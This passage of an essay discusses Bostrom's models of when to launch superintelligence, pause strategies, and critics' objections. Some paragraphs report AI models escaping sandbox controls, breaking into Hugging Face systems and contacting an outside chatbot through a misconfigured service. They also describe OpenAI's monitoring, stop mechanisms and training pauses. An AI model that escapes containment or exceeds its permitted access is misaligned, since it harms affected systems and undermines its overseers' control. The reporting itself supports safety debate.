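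Governments face the same difficulty. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump later said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. An international agreement could also fail after everyone signed it. Bostrom fears that some parties would cheat in secret, or that accusations of cheating would lead to conflict.

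#### Military control and permanent bans

If a pause exempted national security, much of AI development might move from companies to armed forces. Bostrom expects this would put more emphasis on destructive uses and reduce public oversight. It might also make it easier for a small group to seize power using AI, and the safety research might be less competent. An agreement that covered military projects would avoid this, but it would be harder for governments to negotiate and verify.

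Bostrom thinks the strong controls needed to enforce a pause could push society towards totalitarianism. He also worries that a pause might never end. In Binder's model, a yearly chance of permanent stagnation has the same effect as background risk. If each year of waiting carried a 1 percent chance that superintelligence would never arrive, the best wait in the 29-year case would fall to about seven years.

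Weak rules could instead delay useful products by making companies spend time on paperwork that does nothing about the serious risks.

These are mostly objections to particular kinds of pause, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms is. A one-year pause by all the leading developers, with an agreed end date, would be much less likely to lead to a permanent ban than a treaty with no time limit, but it would also improve safety less.

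### Why a late pause may help more

Bostrom argues that safety researchers would make the fastest progress after developers build a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they release it. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly, test it under restrictions and use its abilities in their research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by perhaps a year of fairly fast progress. After that, progress would slow because the easier problems would already be solved.

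If a one-year pause cut the transition risk from 20 to 19 percent when taken early, but from 20 to 10 percent when taken late, the late pause would reduce the risk by ten times as much while exposing people to about the same background risk. Pausing too early might also make a later pause harder to achieve, because if nothing went wrong, people might decide that the first one had been pointless and refuse to stop again.

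A late pause has problems too, because rivals may be close behind and the rewards for launching would be greatest then. Bostrom also expects that systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping more people build biological weapons. If that raised the background risk to 1 percent a year, a short pause would be better than a long one.

Researchers also have to be able to contain the system they are studying. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Developers who wait until they have a dangerous system to build secure places to test it would waste the most valuable part of the pause. Some safety work therefore has to come early, even if most of the delay comes late.

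### What OpenAI's pauses achieved

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to slow its own work, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Engineers used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and extend automated monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, but Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and other research continued.

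The new precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an AI agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job.

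OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Engineers found the cause and added two independent layers of protection against it. They have also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI has also tightened its rules about when to proceed. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in late September the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured evidence of safety before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*,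 published in November, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or withhold the model.

These cases are good evidence that developers can use extra time to make specific repairs. Engineers closed known escape routes, and the monitoring they expanded in August probably helped them catch the September escape quickly. But OpenAI might have made many of the same repairs without stopping, and preventing escapes from a test environment is only part of making superintelligence safe. A company also has an interest in describing its precautions favourably.

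The September pause would have needed to achieve only a little to be worthwhile. If it delayed superintelligence by the full 11 days, it would have added about a one in 40,000 background risk in the 29-year case. To offset that, it would have had to cut a 20 percent transition risk by about one part in 8,000. The starlight wasted in those 11 days would be about one part in 33 billion of the future's value.

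If OpenAI's competitors kept working and one of them was going to build superintelligence first anyway, the pause may not have delayed its arrival at all. The pauses are therefore better evidence of how one company uses a few weeks than of what the whole industry would do with ten years. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

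## What follows if only people alive today count

In the 29-year case, waiting gives humanity its best chance of surviving the launch of superintelligence. But about 170,000 people die every day, and at that rate 1.8 billion would die during the wait. A total utilitarian can accept those deaths for the sake of the far larger number of people who might live later. They weigh much more heavily on a person-affecting view, which gives us no general reason to create additional people.

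In the fourth section of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom gives person-affecting utilitarians two equally important goals: preventing a catastrophe that kills everyone, and developing technology fast enough that people alive today live to enjoy the settled universe.

He was unsure how much a share of the galaxies would be worth to one person. He remarked that Bill Gates does not seem to have dramatically higher wellbeing than many people of modest means. He also did not estimate how much risk present people should accept for the sake of speed.

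On this view, λ, the annual loss from waiting, is roughly the share of people alive today who die each year. Bostrom later used a figure of 2.5 percent. At that rate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about five months, compared with ten million years for a total utilitarian.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supplies the missing numbers. He compares AI development to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with severe heart disease might die during the operation, but without it, a small daily risk of death adds up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

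The paper covers only "mundane" considerations. It leaves out aliens, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and digital minds with moral status, so its analysis does not include the enormous populations in the 2003 paper.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everybody's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

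(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. At 97 percent, the 3 percent chance of success is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people would give up.

The result depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

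### The eight-month wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls at a steady rate while people continue to die of other causes. If *S* is a person's chance of living until the launch and *p* is the risk at that point, their remaining life expectancy is

(1 − *S*) ÷ *m*₀ + *S* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*₁

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 percent) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1 ÷ 1,400). The first part of the sum is the time the person can expect to live before the launch, and the second is the time they can expect afterwards. Waiting lowers both *S* and *p*. The best wait is

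*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

If AI risk is the same as in the 29-year case, 20 percent and falling by a tenth each year, then *r* is 0.1054 and the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304 ÷ 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its natural logarithm is about 0.07, and dividing by *r* gives 0.67 years, or eight months.

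| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe at launch | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's chance of survival | 81% | 96% |
| Remaining life expectancy of people alive today | 1,121 years | 692 years |

The two answers differ because the relevant risk of waiting is higher when only present people count. Each of them has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in a given year, whereas the risk that something else destroys humanity, which is what matters when future generations count, is 0.1 percent a year. Even the eight-month wait makes little difference to present people, since launching at once would lower their life expectancy by less than a year.

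Faster safety research does not always mean a shorter wait. With a starting risk of 20 percent, people should launch at once if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, because they would die faster than the launch became safer. The best wait rises to 2.6 years if the risk halves each year, then drops to 1.3 years if it falls by 90 percent, since most of the work is soon done. Very long waits require a very high risk and slow progress. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the formula gives 31 years. (The published table has 14.3, a slip that a commenter on Bostrom's forum post noticed.)

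Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5 percent a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's population. A rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left to live, because his model spreads deaths evenly across ages, whereas in reality most come late in life. If the death rate among people now alive instead starts at 0.8 percent and climbs to 1 percent over ten years as they age, the best wait is about nine years, with a risk at launch of around 8 percent. That is much longer than eight months, though still much shorter than 29 years.

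### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds assumptions one at a time, keeping the 2.5 percent death rate. The table shows how long it is best to wait after each addition if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
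| Discount future years by 3% a year | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| People are cautious about gambling with their lives | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting future years favours a longer wait here, although it favoured speed for someone who cares about the whole future. People alive today would be risking lives they already value for extra centuries that are mostly far away. At a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 years have a present value of about 33 years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining lifespan. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent.

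If life after the launch would also be much better, impatience instead favors launching earlier, because people want to reach that life sooner. But with 10 percent safety progress and 3 percent discounting, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34 percent, because waiting would still improve people's chance of reaching it.

The last row accounts for the fact that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Bostrom models this by making each additional year worth a little less than the one before, using a figure from research on how people value length of life. Doubling a lifespan then makes it about 1.7 times as valuable, so a person would take the bet only with at least a 60 percent chance of winning. This moderate caution adds about a year to the wait in the 20 percent case.

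### Who gains from haste

The best launch date differs from person to person. Under the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch unless the risk is above 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait four years. This understates how long young people should wait, because the formula assumes their risk of death stays constant. Bostrom assumes that healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have the death rate that superintelligence would give everyone else, so they would lose almost no life expectancy by waiting ten years.

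Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails, and many of them cannot wait for a safer one. Populations in poor countries are younger, but he notes that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The conclusion could change if we counted the young as worse off because they have not yet had a full life. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. The old would then gain less from a launch, and the young could lose the decades that matter most, so it would be best to wait significantly longer. Bostrom suspects that this view comes from confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. In a 1998 study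 of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, though it does not show how they would value another thousand years.

### Hurrying to the last stage, then pausing

In the models so far, people can launch whenever they like. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence) from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it. His figures include the burst of safety progress he expects at the start of that pause.

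In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk. Safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until AGI exists, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next year. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best plan is to pause for about nine months after it arrives. The launch then comes after 5.8 years, at a risk of 9.4 percent.

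If people could also speed up development, they should build AGI immediately and pause for 16 months, launching at a risk of 10.5 percent. Present people would get the benefits four and a half years sooner, but at about one more percentage point of risk. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A total utilitarian would prefer the later of these two launches because, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, it gives humanity a slightly better chance of survival.

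The argument for hurrying relies on a burst of safety progress at the end, whose speed Bostrom chose for illustration, and on developers being able to stop at that point. He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, so a 16-month pause would need competitors to cooperate. If racing to AGI made them less willing to cooperate, the pause would be harder to arrange.

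New medicine that slowed ageing would also be a reason to extend the pause, because it would lower the ordinary death rate. Confidently expecting such medicine would be enough. If people became sure that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time, when the risk from AI could be minimal.

#### Letting tests set the date

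Nobody will know the exact risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Bostrom therefore imagines seven equally likely starting values, from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. He also imagines a series of safety tests. A system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, for example, has a 20 percent chance of failing each test. If developers ran a test straight away, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk to about 20 percent and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent.

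The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it does not, instead of setting a launch date in advance. In one scenario, testing increases the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because systems that look safe no longer have to wait as long as dangerous ones. These benefits are modest, partly because the imagined tests are infrequent and cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They also disappear if developers ignore a failed test.

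### What the paper leaves open

Bostrom does not retract his 2003 conclusion in this paper, since he leaves the impersonal analysis to future work that he says "might never get done". He told a commenter that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the correct one, or the one he would endorse all things considered. It might be one member of a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics gives each plausible theory some influence over the decision.

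He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and attempts to change it have side effects that the models leave out.

Readers could still reasonably find a recommendation in the paper. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this depends on whose interests count. In the version on his website, he calls it "clear" that an early launch would raise our life expectancy, but in the version he posted on the forum he calls it "plausible". "Plausible" is easier to defend, because life expectancy would rise only if superintelligence extended lives greatly and the benefit were shared widely. If only a few thousand billionaires received the treatment, as one commenter suggested, average life expectancy would hardly change.

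### What present people want

Many of the objections accept that present people matter but dispute what is good for them. The researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's post, pointed out that people want more than a long and pleasant life. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He thought AI might make the world easier to understand, since most technology is already a mystery to most people. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk.

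The first reply works for relatives who are already alive. But some people hope to have great-grandchildren or simply want humanity to continue, and the interests of living parents don't cancel out that preference. Leaving it to an analysis of existential risk omits it from the calculation of what present people should want. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström similarly complains that he is alive now and cares about future generations, yet the paper he criticizes gives his concern no weight.

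Another commenter tested how much this omission matters. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy, about 112 of 1,120 years, to make humanity's survival more likely, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months in the 20 percent case. The risk at launch would then fall from 18.6 to about 6 percent. If they would give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

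Sacrificing a tenth implies strong concern for the future, even though it sounds small. An 11-year wait would be best only if each person valued humanity's survival as much as about 3,000 more years of their own life. If they valued it as much as about 1,000 more years, the best wait would be five years.

People disagree about how strong this concern is in practice. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued on the same page that nearly everyone, including politicians, would regard the end of humanity as a terrible loss even if everyone alive today lived happily to the end. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and may even leave those generations worse off through debt. A commenter who sided with him cited a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it "in the most straightforward and unqualified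 way". The budgets and the survey are good evidence that people do not give all future generations equal weight, but they do not show that people give them no weight at all. The calculation above suggests that a moderate weight would change the date by years.

Habryka also asked what the same reasoning would have implied for earlier generations, who were dying too and could have gambled humanity's future on very slim chances of immortality. In Bostrom's model, a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years would justify the gamble, because it is worth more than 40 certain years, but a 2 percent chance would not. A generation that gambled at 3 percent odds would probably have been the last.

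#### The same odds, in a different form

Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can also represent the share of people who die. A commenter used this point to object to the 97 percent figure, proposing a deal in which the launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as in the original gamble, and humanity survives. Hardly anyone would accept this deal, which raises the question of why anyone should accept the gamble.

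Bostrom answered that the simple model identifies only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling the risk acceptable would be misleading. He added that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that letting technology progress is not, and that the deal produces very unequal lives. These are good reasons to see the deal as worse in some respects, but they are also reasons to think that average life expectancy is not enough to judge either the deal or the gamble.

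#### Who consents to the operation

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but if a company launches superintelligence and it goes wrong, people who objected die along with those who agreed. Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000.

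Kulveit also asked where the patient's wishes came in, and Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not make the surgery comparison fit, because much of the comparison's appeal comes from the patient's right to choose.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause" that lets him tell alarmed readers that the results merely follow from one ethical view, while the rest of the paper encourages people to hurry. He thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postpone the one that might support the opposite conclusion. The choice of topic affects what readers are likely to conclude from the calculations, even though it doesn't make them wrong.

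### How supporters of speed read it

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration and forget its assumptions, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Three days after Bostrom posted the paper, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised its message as "so we should go for it", though he added that a pause might make sense near the end. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* described a "striking evolution" in Bostrom's thinking. The change is smaller than it looks, since he had already told person-affecting utilitarians in 2003 to emphasise speed, and has now tried to calculate how much.

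One commenter on the forum post welcomed the paper for breaking what he called a taboo on LessWrong against admitting that a pause would harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. He would go further than Bostrom and usually put people who are alive now or will soon exist ahead of speculation about the next million years. He also conceded that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. His position is reasonable, and more cautious than the 97 percent figure might suggest. Under Bostrom's formula, an immediate launch is best if the risk is 5 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, but waiting more than nine years is best if the risk is 50 percent.

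### If nobody died of old age

The chance of living for billions of years among the stars, which the 2003 paper gave as a reason for present people to hurry, hardly affects when they should launch AI. If a successful launch let people live for a billion years instead of 1,400, the best wait in the 20 percent case would fall only from eight months to five. Once the possible lifespan is far longer than an ordinary one, extending it further changes little, because people mainly want to maximise their chance of surviving to receive it. The starlight lost during the wait matters even less to them, since no living person needs more than a tiny fraction of it.

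The 2026 paper's case for speed therefore rests on people dying now, as does Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths. A cure for ageing that did not require superintelligence would remove most of that case, even though stars would still burn unused at the same rate. Bostrom told a commenter that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for AI, and that if people could become safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.
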